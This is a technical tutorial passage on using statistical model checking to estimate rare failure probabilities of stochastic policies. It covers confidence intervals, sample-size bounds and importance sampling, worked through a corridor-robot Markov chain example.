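# Estimating Rare Failure Probabilities of Stochastic Policies by Statistical Model Checking

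## Policies, Markov chains and what statistical model checking estimates

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system with random behaviour is to satisfy or violate a precisely stated property. A computer simulates the system many times, checks each run against the property, and uses the number of runs that satisfy it to calculate an estimate with an error bound. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed an early version in 2002. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists a dozen tools that implement the method and case studies ranging from hardware to biology and cybersecurity.

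Statistical model checking can be used to check a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as a robot's controller or a neural network that has learned to play a game. A policy fit for use should fail rarely, which makes its failure probability hard to estimate. If a run fails with probability p, it takes on the order of 1/p runs of plain simulation to learn much about p. Importance sampling and importance splitting are two families of techniques for getting more information about failures from the same amount of simulation.

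### From a policy to a Markov chain

The usual model of a decision-maker in a random environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function. For each state and each action available there, the transition function gives a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, which is why the process is called "Markov". The model does not specify which action is chosen. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, a report on a comparison of verification tools, call such choices "unquantified", meaning that they have no assigned probabilities and that either a controller or an adversary may make them.

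A policy determines how actions are chosen in each state. In its simplest form, it is a function from states to actions. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses this form for trained neural networks. A stochastic policy instead gives each state a probability distribution over actions. Verification papers also call a policy a "scheduler" or "strategy". If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action then leads to s′, then the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy is the sum of π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′) over all actions a. Fixing the policy therefore gives a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain, with a set of states, an initial state, and one distribution over successors for each state. This also works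 for policies with memory if the state includes the policy's memory.

The running example is a robot that moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10, starting at position 1. The run ends safely if the robot reaches position 0, where it docks, and ends in failure if it reaches position 10, where it falls off a ledge. From every position in between, it moves up by one with probability 1/4 and down by one with probability 3/4. The randomness could come from the policy, which chooses "up" with probability 1/4. It could also come from the floor, if the policy always chooses "down" but the wheels slip with probability 1/4 and carry the robot up instead. Both cases induce the same Markov chain, and the probability of failure depends only on that chain.

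The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the run through positions 1, 2, 1, 0 has probability 1/4 · 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/64. The failure probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end at position 10, so we can ask how safe the policy is by asking how large p is.

A simulation-based method needs a fixed policy. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that the technique does not apply to models that mix random choices with choices that have no assigned probabilities, because a simulator has no distribution from which to draw the latter. When Budde and colleagues ran their experiments on Markov decision processes from a benchmark collection, they resolved every open choice uniformly at random. This is itself an arbitrary policy, and their results hold only for that policy. Where choices have to stay open, as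 with the moves of an unknown environment, the meaningful quantity is the worst case over policies.

### What counts as failure

"The robot falls off the ledge" is easy to check. Other requirements involve order and time, and for these verification researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The version in Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, starts from basic statements that are true or false in a single state, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds four operators:

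| Operator | Meaning for a run |
|---|---|
| X a | a holds in the next state |
| Fᵗ a | a holds at least once within time t |
| Gᵗ a | a holds at every moment up to time t |
| a Uᵗ b | b holds at some moment within time t, and a holds at every moment before that |

Time can mean steps or, in models with random delays, real time. The operators F and G are duals: a run violates "always safe up to t" exactly when it satisfies "unsafe at least once within t". The failure probability is therefore the same whether one states the requirement as a safety property and estimates the probability of violating it, or states the failure directly. Operators can also be nested. For example, "within 1,000 steps there begins a stretch of 50 steps during which the battery is nearly empty" puts a G inside an F, and checking whether a run satisfies it requires looking at more than one state.

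Each simulated run gets a yes or a no. For "a until b within t", the simulator checks the property as it generates the run. If b holds in the current state, the answer is yes. If neither a nor b holds, or if time has run out without b, the answer is no. Otherwise the simulator draws the next state and repeats the check. It therefore generates only as much of the run as the answer requires, which can save much work when most runs are decided early.

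The time bound guarantees that the simulator can decide whether each run satisfies the property. The corridor property, "above position 0 until at position 10", has no time bound. Without a bound, a simulator must recognise when a run has entered a part of the chain from which it can never reach failure. Budde and colleagues point out that detecting such a trap may require storing every state visited, but that in most verification models each trap is a single state that the simulator can recognise at once. Position 0 is such a state, and a corridor run reaches one end or the other with probability 1, after about two steps on average.

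However, a time bound can change the probability a great deal. The robot needs at least nine steps to reach the ledge, and it takes exactly nine only if it moves up every time, which has probability (1/4)⁹ ≈ 3.8×10⁻⁶. With a limit of eleven steps, eight more routes become possible, each with one step down, and the probability rises to about 9.5×10⁻⁶. A failure probability is incomplete without its time bound unless the runs end by themselves, as they do here.

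### Computing the probability exactly

For a chain this small nobody needs simulation. Let h(i) be the probability of reaching position 10 before position 0 when the robot stands at position i. Then h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1. For every position in between, the robot takes one step and continues from wherever it lands, so

h(i) = ¼ · h(i+1) + ¾ · h(i−1).

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

h(i+1) − h(i) = 3 · [h(i) − h(i−1)].

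Each difference between neighbouring positions is three times the one below it. The lowest difference is h(1) − h(0), which is p itself, because the robot starts at position 1. The ten differences are therefore p, 3p, 9p and so on up to 3⁹p, and together they must cover the whole distance from 0 to 1:

p · (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹) = p · (3¹⁰ − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1.

Hence p = (3 − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1) = 1/29,524 ≈ 3.39×10⁻⁵, so about one run in thirty thousand fails. The same argument gives h(i) = (3ⁱ − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1) for the other positions. The failure probability is about 0.004 from position 5. From position 9, one step from the ledge, it is about one third, and the robot otherwise gets back to the dock.

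Numerical model checking does this kind of calculation by machine. Without a time bound, the program solves one equation per state. With a bound of t steps, it can start by assigning the value 1 to the failure states and 0 to all others. It then updates the values t times, keeping them fixed at the states that settle the property and replacing every other state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. The same method works for trained policies. Gross and Spieker build the induced chain outward from the initial state. For each state they reach, they query the neural network for its action and add only the states to which that action can lead. They then run the model checker Storm on the finished chain, which gives an exact result. Rare failures don't make the calculation harder, since the equations for the corridor would be no easier if p were one half.

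The number of states limits numerical model checking. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured this limit on 2004 computers in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*. Their numerical method kept three numbers per state in memory, which limited it to 31 million states in 700 megabytes. Computers now have far more memory, but the number of states can grow quickly with the size of the model. One of their examples, a server that polls n stations in turn, has a state space that grows as n · 2ⁿ, so each added station more than doubles it. In another, a robot follows a fixed route along two edges of an n-by-n grid while a janitor moves at random and sometimes blocks the way. Every position of the robot combines with every position of the janitor, so the number of states grows as n³. The number of states multiplies in the same way when a policy reads several sensors.

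A simulator can avoid this problem because it needs to store only the current state. In the 2004 comparison, the statistical method never ran out of memory. Legay and Delahaye add that the method also works for infinite state spaces and systems whose internal workings are hidden, since it only needs to produce runs, and that these runs can be done in parallel on many machines. Its drawback is accuracy. Younes and colleagues found that a statistical method needs additional runs to become more precise, while a numerical method needs almost no extra computation.

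Younes and colleagues nevertheless concluded that simulation could be a first resort when high accuracy is not a priority. Their statistical method tested whether a probability lay above or below a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.5, and it tolerated wrong answers whenever the true value fell within 0.005 of the threshold. In one example about 400 runs were enough. They note that estimating a probability is harder than testing it against a threshold. For the corridor, the tolerance would be more than a hundred times p, so the number of runs those tests needed is no guide to the number needed to measure rare failures.

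### Estimating the probability from runs

Suppose the simulator produces n independent runs. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The natural estimate of p is the fraction of failures,

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n.

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the quantity it estimates. Each Xᵢ has expected value p, so p̂ is unbiased for every n. Unbiasedness alone does not make an estimate accurate. For example, a single run gives an unbiased estimate of the corridor's p, but that estimate is always 0 or 1.

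A good estimator differs from a poor one mostly in its variance, the expected squared distance between the estimate and its expected value. For one run the variance is p(1 − p), and for the average of n runs it is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error in the same units as p. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

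Absolute error is the distance of an estimate from p. Jegourel and colleagues define relative error as the standard deviation divided by the expected value, which for n runs is √((1 − p)/(np)). After 10,000 corridor runs the standard deviation is about 0.00006, which is small as an absolute error, but the relative error is 1.72, so the typical error is larger than p itself. Relative error is the right measure for rare failures because, for a fixed number of runs, it grows without limit as p shrinks, while a small absolute error can still be too large to distinguish between policies. For example, an estimate accurate to within 0.01 can't help an engineer choose between a policy that fails once in thirty thousand runs and one that fails once in three thousand, because both failure probabilities are within 0.01 of zero.

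An estimate normally comes with a confidence interval, a range, computed from the runs, that should contain p. The procedure that computes the interval has a nominal confidence level, commonly 95 percent. Its coverage is the probability, over repetitions of the whole experiment, that it produces an interval containing p, and this may differ from the nominal level. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound only if its coverage reaches the nominal level for every possible value of p. They reject the weaker standard of reaching it on average over all values of p, because a method that meets that standard can still be wrong too often for particular values.

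The best-known method, the Wald interval, is unreliable when p is small. It takes p̂ plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations for a nominal coverage of 95 percent. In 10,000 runs of the corridor, the chance of seeing no failures is about 71 percent. The estimate p̂ and its estimated standard deviation are then both 0, so the interval is the single point 0, which does not contain p. The coverage is therefore about 29 percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and has coverage of at least 95 percent for every p. With no failures in 10,000 runs, it extends from 0 to about 0.00037, which contains p, but its upper end is eleven times p.

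## Why plain simulation needs about one over p runs

Plain simulation needs far fewer runs to show that p lies below some limit than to estimate p accurately.

### Certifying a bound after no failures

Suppose a policy must fail less often than once in 100,000 runs, so the limit is b = 10⁻⁵. An engineer simulates n independent runs and sees no failure. If p were equal to b, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − b)ⁿ, and if p were larger it would be smaller still. The engineer therefore picks a small error probability δ and makes n large enough that

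(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − b)). For small b the denominator is almost exactly b, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / b.

At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996. Rounding this up to 3 gives the "rule of three": after n runs without a failure, p is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The limit of 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes only 2.3 times as many runs, but lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many. No other analysis of the same yes-or-no outcomes can establish the limit with fewer runs at the same confidence, because a clean record is the strongest evidence they can provide.

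The 95 percent confidence level means that a policy with p at or above b would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that p is below b also depends on how plausible the different values of p were beforehand, so it need not be 0.95. After n runs with no failures, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval ends at about 3.7/n rather than 3/n because the 5 percent is split equally between its two ends.

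A policy that meets the limit can easily fail this test. Certifying a limit of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The corridor policy meets that limit, with p ≈ 3.4×10⁻⁵, but it completes 30,000 runs without a failure only 36 percent of the time. A test planned with more runs can allow some failures at the same confidence. With about 47,400 runs, it can allow one failure, and the corridor policy passes 52 percent of the time. With about 105,000 runs, it can allow five, and the policy passes 85 percent of the time.

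The engineer has to choose one of these plans before the first run. Someone who plans for no failures, sees one, and extends the experiment to 47,400 runs gives a bad policy two chances to pass, which raises the error probability from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

### Estimating p to a given relative error

The relative error of plain simulation is √((1 − p)/(np)). Setting it equal to a target r and solving for n gives

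n = (1 − p) / (p r²).

In the corridor, (1 − p)/p is 29,523, so a relative error of 10 percent takes about 2.95 million runs. These runs contain 100 failures on average. The expected number of failures, np, is about 1/r² for any small p, so it would be nearly the same if failures were rarer. Precision depends on how many failures the engineer sees, and each one takes 1/p runs on average.

A relative error of 10 percent here means one standard deviation, so about a third of such experiments would miss p by more than 10 percent. For an estimate to fall within 10 percent of p with 95 percent confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must fit within that margin. This takes 1.96² times as many runs, or about 11.3 million, with about 384 expected failures.

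Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, give a more extreme case. With p = 10⁻¹³ and 10¹⁰ runs, the estimate is 0 with probability above 0.999. Otherwise it is at least 10⁻¹⁰, a thousand times too high. By the rule of three, no failures in 10¹⁰ runs puts p below 3×10⁻¹⁰, which is still 3,000 times the true value. Their conclusion that an estimate of 0 gives no information about p is therefore only slightly too strong. A relative error of 10 percent would take 10¹⁵ runs, or about 32 years at a million runs per second.

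### Why absolute-error bounds mislead

Many tools ask the user for an absolute error ε and work out the number of runs from it. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, observe that most rules for ending a simulation measure error this way. A common basis is Hoeffding's inequality, which for yes-or-no outcomes coincides with a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. For every p, the probability that the estimate misses by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

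n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The formula does not contain p, so a user can apply it without knowing anything about the system. At 95 percent confidence, keeping the error within ε = 0.01 takes 18,445 runs, but that error is far too large for a p as small as the corridor's.

The user could choose a smaller ε, such as p/10, which is about 3.4×10⁻⁶ in the corridor. The formula then gives about 1.6×10¹¹ runs, some 14,000 times the 11.3 million above. Most of that factor comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for p = 1/2, where a single run has variance 1/4, while a corridor run has variance of about p, which is some 7,400 times smaller. The remaining factor of about 1.9 is slack in the inequality. Because ε has to shrink along with p, the number of runs given by the formula grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p. Hoeffding's bound is correct, but it greatly overstates how many runs plain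 simulation needs to measure rare failures.

### Intervals that keep their confidence level

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this waste by using the distribution of the failure count itself. Suppose k of n runs fail. The upper end of the interval is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2. The lower end is the value at which k or more would have probability δ/2, or 0 if k is 0. The upper end is therefore the 1 − δ/2 quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, and the lower end is the δ/2 quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution.

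The guarantee follows directly from this construction. The upper end falls below the true p only if the count is so low that a count that low or lower has probability less than δ/2 under the true p. The same holds for the lower end and high counts, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ. For small p, the width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures:

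| Failures seen | Corridor runs this takes on average | 95 percent interval, as multiples of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,524 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 295,240 | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.95 million | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 29.5 million | 0.94 to 1.06 |

When the user fixes the number of runs in advance, the Okamoto bound and the Clopper–Pearson interval both meet the standard of soundness that Budde and colleagues set. The Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang methods also meet it, and they give the shortest intervals in a specific sense, but they take much more computation. The methods that fail, including the Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals, rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many runs are approximately normally distributed. A corrected version of Wilson's interval nearly meets the standard, but at high confidence levels its coverage is too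 low when p is near 1 or, as with rare failures, near 0.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson over Okamoto because it needs fewer runs. For an absolute error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, Okamoto needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701, a maximum it reaches when half the runs fail.

More methods fail when the number of runs depends on the results so far, as when the simulator recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. In the corridor, the first run almost certainly ends at the dock, so the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 0 and the simulator stops. The Clopper–Pearson interval does not shrink to a point, but Budde and colleagues class this stopping rule as unsound for it too. The estimate and the width of the interval are correlated, so a stretch with unusually few failures makes the estimate too low and the interval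 narrow at the same time.

Requiring a minimum number of runs only partly helps. *Efficient Stopping Rules* (Mnih, 2008) tested a stopping rule that has such a minimum and relies on the normal approximation. The rule should have missed its target 10 percent of the time, but on one test distribution it missed 35.5 percent of the time with a minimum of 30 samples and 13.1 percent with a minimum of 500.

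Unsound methods are common in practice. Budde and colleagues found that five of the eight surveyed tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, though three of those five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. Only two of the ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a given error used a sound method by default. A sound alternative is to first use part of δ to compute a rough interval for p, then calculate how many runs the worst value in that interval would need.

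### Stopping after a fixed number of failures

The formula for relative error has a circularity that absolute error avoids, because the number of runs it prescribes depends on the unknown p. Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, dealt with it by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of runs. For yes-or-no runs, a relative tolerance ε and an error probability δ, the simulator continues until the number of failures reaches

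1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ) / ε²

and then divides the number of failures by the number of runs.

The wait for each failure averages 1/p runs, so if p is ten times smaller, the simulator automatically runs about ten times longer. Averaging k waits gives a relative error of about 1/√k, whatever the value of p. The estimate lies within a factor of 1 ± ε of p with probability above 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 10 percent (ε = 0.1) at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the threshold is 1,167 failures, which takes about 34.5 million runs in the corridor.

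This is three times the 11.3 million that the normal approximation suggested. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, attributes the excess to the analysis and removes most of it by adding randomness. His simulator draws an exponential waiting time with mean 1 for each run, stops at the k-th failure, and reports (k − 1)/R, where R is the sum of the waiting times. The times between failures are then exactly exponential, so the distribution of the relative error does not depend on p, and the user can calculate the required k without approximation. For 10 percent relative error and 95 percent confidence, k is 388, which takes about 11.5 million corridor runs on average. The estimate is also unbiased, unlike the one from the original rule. In Huber's comparison at p = 0.01, his method needed only 2.5 percent more runs than someone who already knew p would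 have to plan for.

### The lower bound and what it assumes

Huber's method is therefore close to the best possible for plain simulation. Dagum and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better. Their result covers any random outcome Z between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance σ². As Mnih states it, a rule that guarantees relative tolerance ε and error probability δ for every such distribution needs, on average, at least

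c · max(σ², εμ) / (ε²μ²) · ln(2/δ)

samples, where c is a constant. They also gave an algorithm that attains this bound up to a constant factor. For a yes-or-no run, μ is p and σ² is p(1 − p), so for small p the bound is proportional to (1 − p)/(pε²), the same expression as in the derivation above.

The proof uses the fact that an estimator accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε can also test whether the failure probability is p or the slightly smaller p/(1 + ε)². Abraham Wald had shown that the sequential probability ratio test makes such distinctions with the fewest runs on average for given error probabilities, so every such estimator needs at least that many. Huber applies this argument to yes-or-no runs and obtains an explicit lower bound, which is about 84/p runs for 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, or 2.5 million in the corridor. His own method needs 388/p, and he thinks it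 likely that the true minimum lies near this higher figure. When the target is a typical relative error r instead of a confidence statement, Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) show that the best guaranteed number of runs is about 1/(pr²) for small r and p tending to 0, and that a stopping rule attains it.

Knowing the rough size of p in advance would not help much, because the proof uses only two nearby values that the estimator must tell apart. The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the unmodified system, and that the estimator learns from each one only whether it failed. A corridor run that climbs to position 9 and then returns to the dock therefore counts the same as one that docks on its first step, although the first run came within one step of failure. The bound does not apply to the exact calculation for the corridor, because that calculation uses the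 transition probabilities and does not sample.

Importance sampling simulates a modified system and replaces each yes-or-no result with a weighted value that has the same mean p but, if the modification is well chosen, a much smaller variance. Importance splitting drops the independence of complete runs and uses the states they pass through on the way to failure. A smaller variance alone does not remove the dependence on 1/p. If the engineer knows only that the weighted values lie between 0 and 1, the term εμ in the formula of Dagum and colleagues keeps the number of runs needed for a guarantee at least proportional to 1/(εp), however small the variance is. Reducing it further requires more knowledge about the weights, such as a proven upper limit well below 1.

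## How importance sampling changes the chain and corrects the result

Let P(s, s′) be the probability that the induced Markov chain moves from state s to state s′. Importance sampling replaces P with transition probabilities P′, called the proposal distribution, that make failure more common. It then weights each run by the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under P′. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces the method to two June 1949 reports by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who were studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. They first called it "quota sampling", and the present name appeared in print in 1950.

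### The weighted estimator

If a run ω passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₜ, its weight, or likelihood ratio, is

W(ω) = P(ω)/P′(ω) = [P(s₀, s₁)/P′(s₀, s₁)] · … · [P(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)/P′(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)].

The simulator starts with a weight of 1 and multiplies it by one more ratio after each step, so it does not have to store the run. As before, let Xᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate from n runs is

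p̂ = (X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + XₙWₙ)/n.

This estimate is unbiased. Let E′ denote the expected value when P′ generates the runs. Summing over all failing runs gives

E′[XW] = Σ P′(ω) · P(ω)/P′(ω) = Σ P(ω) = p.

The cancellation works only if P′(ω) is positive for every failing run ω that is possible under P. This is the support condition. Barbot and colleagues state it for single steps: P′ may add transitions, but it may remove only those that lead to the state from which failure is impossible. If P′ removes any other transition that a failing run can use, the estimate is too low on average. Suppose the robot in the corridor always moves up under P′. Every run then takes nine steps and has weight (1/4)⁹ ≈ 3.8×10⁻⁶. Every estimate is therefore the same, but only about one-ninth of the true probability, because P′ never produces a failing run that includes a step down.

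The variance follows from a similar sum:

E′[(XW)²] = Σ P′(ω) · W(ω)² = Σ P(ω) · W(ω) = p · w,

where w is the average weight of a failing run when the *original* chain generates the runs. The variance of one weighted result is therefore p(w − p), and the relative error after n runs is

√((w/p − 1)/n).

In plain simulation every weight is 1, so w = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A good proposal brings w close to p. It cannot go below p, because the variance would then be negative. If w is above 1, importance sampling is worse than plain simulation.

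When the engineer changes only a stochastic policy, the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio for each step. If the original policy is π and the new one is π′, the ratio for taking action a in state s is π(a | s)/π′(a | s), so the engineer can compute the weight without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. This works for the robot whose policy chooses "up" with probability 1/4, but not for the robot that always chooses "down" on a slippery floor. The second robot's original policy gives "up" probability 0, so any run in which the new policy chooses "up" has weight 0. The engineer has to change the slip probability instead, which requires knowing it and being able to control it in the simulator.

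### Swapping the corridor's two probabilities

A simple proposal for the corridor swaps the two probabilities, so that the robot moves up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. Each step up then multiplies the weight by (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and each step down multiplies it by 3. A failing run climbs from position 1 to position 10, so it has exactly nine more steps up than down, whatever path it takes. Every failing run therefore has the same weight, 3⁻⁹ ≈ 5.08×10⁻⁵.

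The estimate is 3⁻⁹ times the fraction of runs that fail under the proposal. The estimate's expected value is p, so that fraction averages p/3⁻⁹ = 19,683/29,524, or about two thirds. The average weight w is also 3⁻⁹, so w/p − 1 is almost exactly one half, and the relative error after n runs is √(1/(2n)). A relative error of 10 percent takes 50 runs instead of 2.95 million.

The swap reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of runs, because each run is longer. A run takes about 2 steps on average in the original chain and about 11 in the swapped chain. The swap therefore cuts the total number of steps by a factor of about 10,000, compared with 59,000 for the number of runs.

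Because the weight has only one value other than 0, the engineer can also compute a sound confidence interval. The number of failures in a fixed number of swapped runs is binomial, as in plain simulation, but with a failure probability of about 2/3 instead of p. If 33 of 50 runs fail, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for that probability is 0.512 to 0.788. Multiplying both ends by 3⁻⁹ gives an interval for p of 2.6×10⁻⁵ to 4.0×10⁻⁵. With most proposals, the weights differ between failing runs, so the interval can't be computed this way.

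### The chain with zero variance

A third of the swapped chain's runs still end at the dock and contribute zero to the estimate. The variance is zero only if every run fails and has weight p. Then P′(ω) = P(ω)/p for each failing run ω, which is the probability of ω under the original chain given that the run fails.

The engineer can generate such runs one step at a time. Let μ(s) be the probability of eventual failure from state s, which was h(i) in the corridor. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run at s goes next to s′, given that it will eventually fail, is

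P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) · μ(s′)/μ(s).

These probabilities add up to 1 because μ(s) is the average of μ(s′) over the possible next states. Each step multiplies the weight by μ(s)/μ(s′). Over a whole run, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave μ at the start divided by μ at the failure state, which is p/1 = p.

In the corridor, μ(i) = (3ⁱ − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1), so the probability of moving up from position i is (1/4) · (3ⁱ⁺¹ − 1)/(3ⁱ − 1). The probability is 1 at position 1, 0.8125 at position 2 and 0.769 at position 3, and it approaches 0.75 further up. The chain never docks because a docked run cannot fail. Far from the dock, it behaves almost like the swapped chain.

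A single run of this chain gives the exact value of μ at the initial state, which is all the engineer wants, but building the chain requires knowing μ at every state. Barbot and colleagues conclude that the result has no direct practical use. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) notes the same circularity beyond Markov chains: for any nonnegative random quantity, the distribution with the least variance depends on the mean that the simulation is supposed to estimate.

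However, an approximation of μ can still give a good proposal. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, replace μ with a function v that is easier to compute and set

P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) · v(s′)/w(s),

where w(s) is the sum of P(s, s′) · v(s′) over all next states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying v by a constant changes nothing, so v only has to get the ratios between neighbouring states roughly right. An engineer may know these ratios without having any idea how large p is. In reliability models, simple rules that make component failures more likely play the same role. The engineer can also fit the proposal to earlier runs, and *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) connects one such fitting method to the zero-variance chain.

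The swap is an approximation of this kind. L'Ecuyer (2011), in *Approximate Zero-Variance Simulation in Rare Event Settings*, obtains it by dropping the small terms from μ, which in the corridor leaves v(i) = 3ⁱ up to a constant. The approximation is worst at the dock, where v is 1 although μ is 0. Setting v(0) = 0 corrects this. The robot then always moves up from position 1 and follows the swapped probabilities everywhere else. Each visit to position 1 multiplies the weight by an extra factor of 3/4, so the weights differ slightly between runs. But no run is wasted by ending at the dock, and four runs are enough for a relative error of 10 percent.

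| Chain that generates the runs | Share of runs that fail | Weight of a failing run | Runs for 10 percent relative error | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0034 percent | 1 | 2.95 million | 2.0 |
| Swapped | 67 percent | 3⁻⁹ | 50 | 11.3 |
| Swapped, but always up from position 1 | 100 percent | 3⁻⁹ · (3/4)ᵏ after k visits to position 1 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Zero-variance | 100 percent | p | 1 | 16.0 |

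### Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency

An engineer cannot tell from fifty runs for one corridor how well the method would work if failures were much rarer. Researchers therefore study families of problems in which p tends to 0, such as a series of increasingly long corridors, and examine how the variance changes as p decreases.

A method has bounded relative error if the standard deviation of XW, divided by p, stays below a fixed limit as p tends to 0, so the number of runs needed for a given relative error also stays bounded. L'Ecuyer shows that the swap has this property as the corridor grows. With a ledge at position 20, p is about 5.7×10⁻¹⁰, and plain simulation needs about 1.7×10¹¹ runs for a relative error of 10 percent. The swapped chain still needs 50, although each run takes about 25 steps. If instead the corridor keeps its length and the probability of a step up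 tends to 0, failures become rarer and the relative error of the swap tends to 0.

Logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic optimality, is a weaker requirement:

ln E′[(XW)²] / ln p → 2 as p → 0.

The best possible limit is 2 because, as Choi and Glynn (2025) point out in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, the second moment of any unbiased estimator is at least p². For plain simulation, they note, it is p, which gives a ratio of 1. Logarithmic efficiency allows the relative error to grow as p falls, but only slowly. If the second moment is p² · ln(1/p), for example, the required number of runs roughly doubles when p falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, while plain simulation needs 10,000 times as many. In general, as *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) explains, the number of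 runs grows subexponentially in ln(1/p), or more slowly than any power of 1/p.

Neither criterion accounts for the time each run takes. L'Ecuyer and colleagues add that a bounded relative error does not guarantee a good estimate of the variance, which the engineer needs for an ordinary confidence interval. Estimating the variance well also requires control over higher powers of the weights.

### Changes that depend on the state

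The swap applies the same new probabilities at every position between the ends, while the zero-variance chain's probabilities vary by position. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, call the first kind of change state-independent and the second state-dependent. A state-dependent change can be more precise, but setting every transition probability separately is infeasible in a large model. Barbot and colleagues note that a state-dependent change generally takes memory proportional to the number of states, which statistical model checking is meant to avoid.

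L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. They estimate the probability that the average of n independent random steps exceeds a threshold above its expected value. This probability falls exponentially as n grows. The best state-independent change shifts the distribution of every step so that its mean equals the threshold. It is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error, and the number of runs needed grows as √n. A state-dependent change recalculates before each step what mean the remaining steps need to reach the target. When the steps have a normal distribution, this achieves bounded relative error because it keeps the total's excess over the target bounded. The weight depends exponentially on this excess, and under the state-independent change the total often passes the target by an amount that grows as √n.

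With a time limit, the ideal change also depends on the number of steps left, not just the position. In the original chain, the robot reaches the ledge within eleven steps with probability 9.5×10⁻⁶. The swapped chain does so in only 19 percent of its runs, and estimating the probability with a relative error of 10 percent takes 433 runs. In the zero-variance chain for this property, a robot at position 1 with nine steps left would move up at every step.

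### Why weights spread as runs lengthen

A weight is the product of one factor per step, so its logarithm is a sum that usually varies more as the run gets longer. The mean weight over all runs of a fixed length, failing or not, stays exactly 1 if P′ keeps every transition of P. So as the weights spread, most shrink towards 0 and a few become very large. If the corridor had no ends, a typical swapped run of 20 steps would have 15 steps up and 5 down, and a weight of 3⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000017, even though the mean would still be 1.

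Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show how fast this happens when the ratios of the single steps are independent and have the same distribution. The mean squared weight after T steps is then the mean squared ratio of one step raised to the power T. For a swap of two probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ, the mean squared ratio is

A = (ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³) / (ρ(1 − ρ)),

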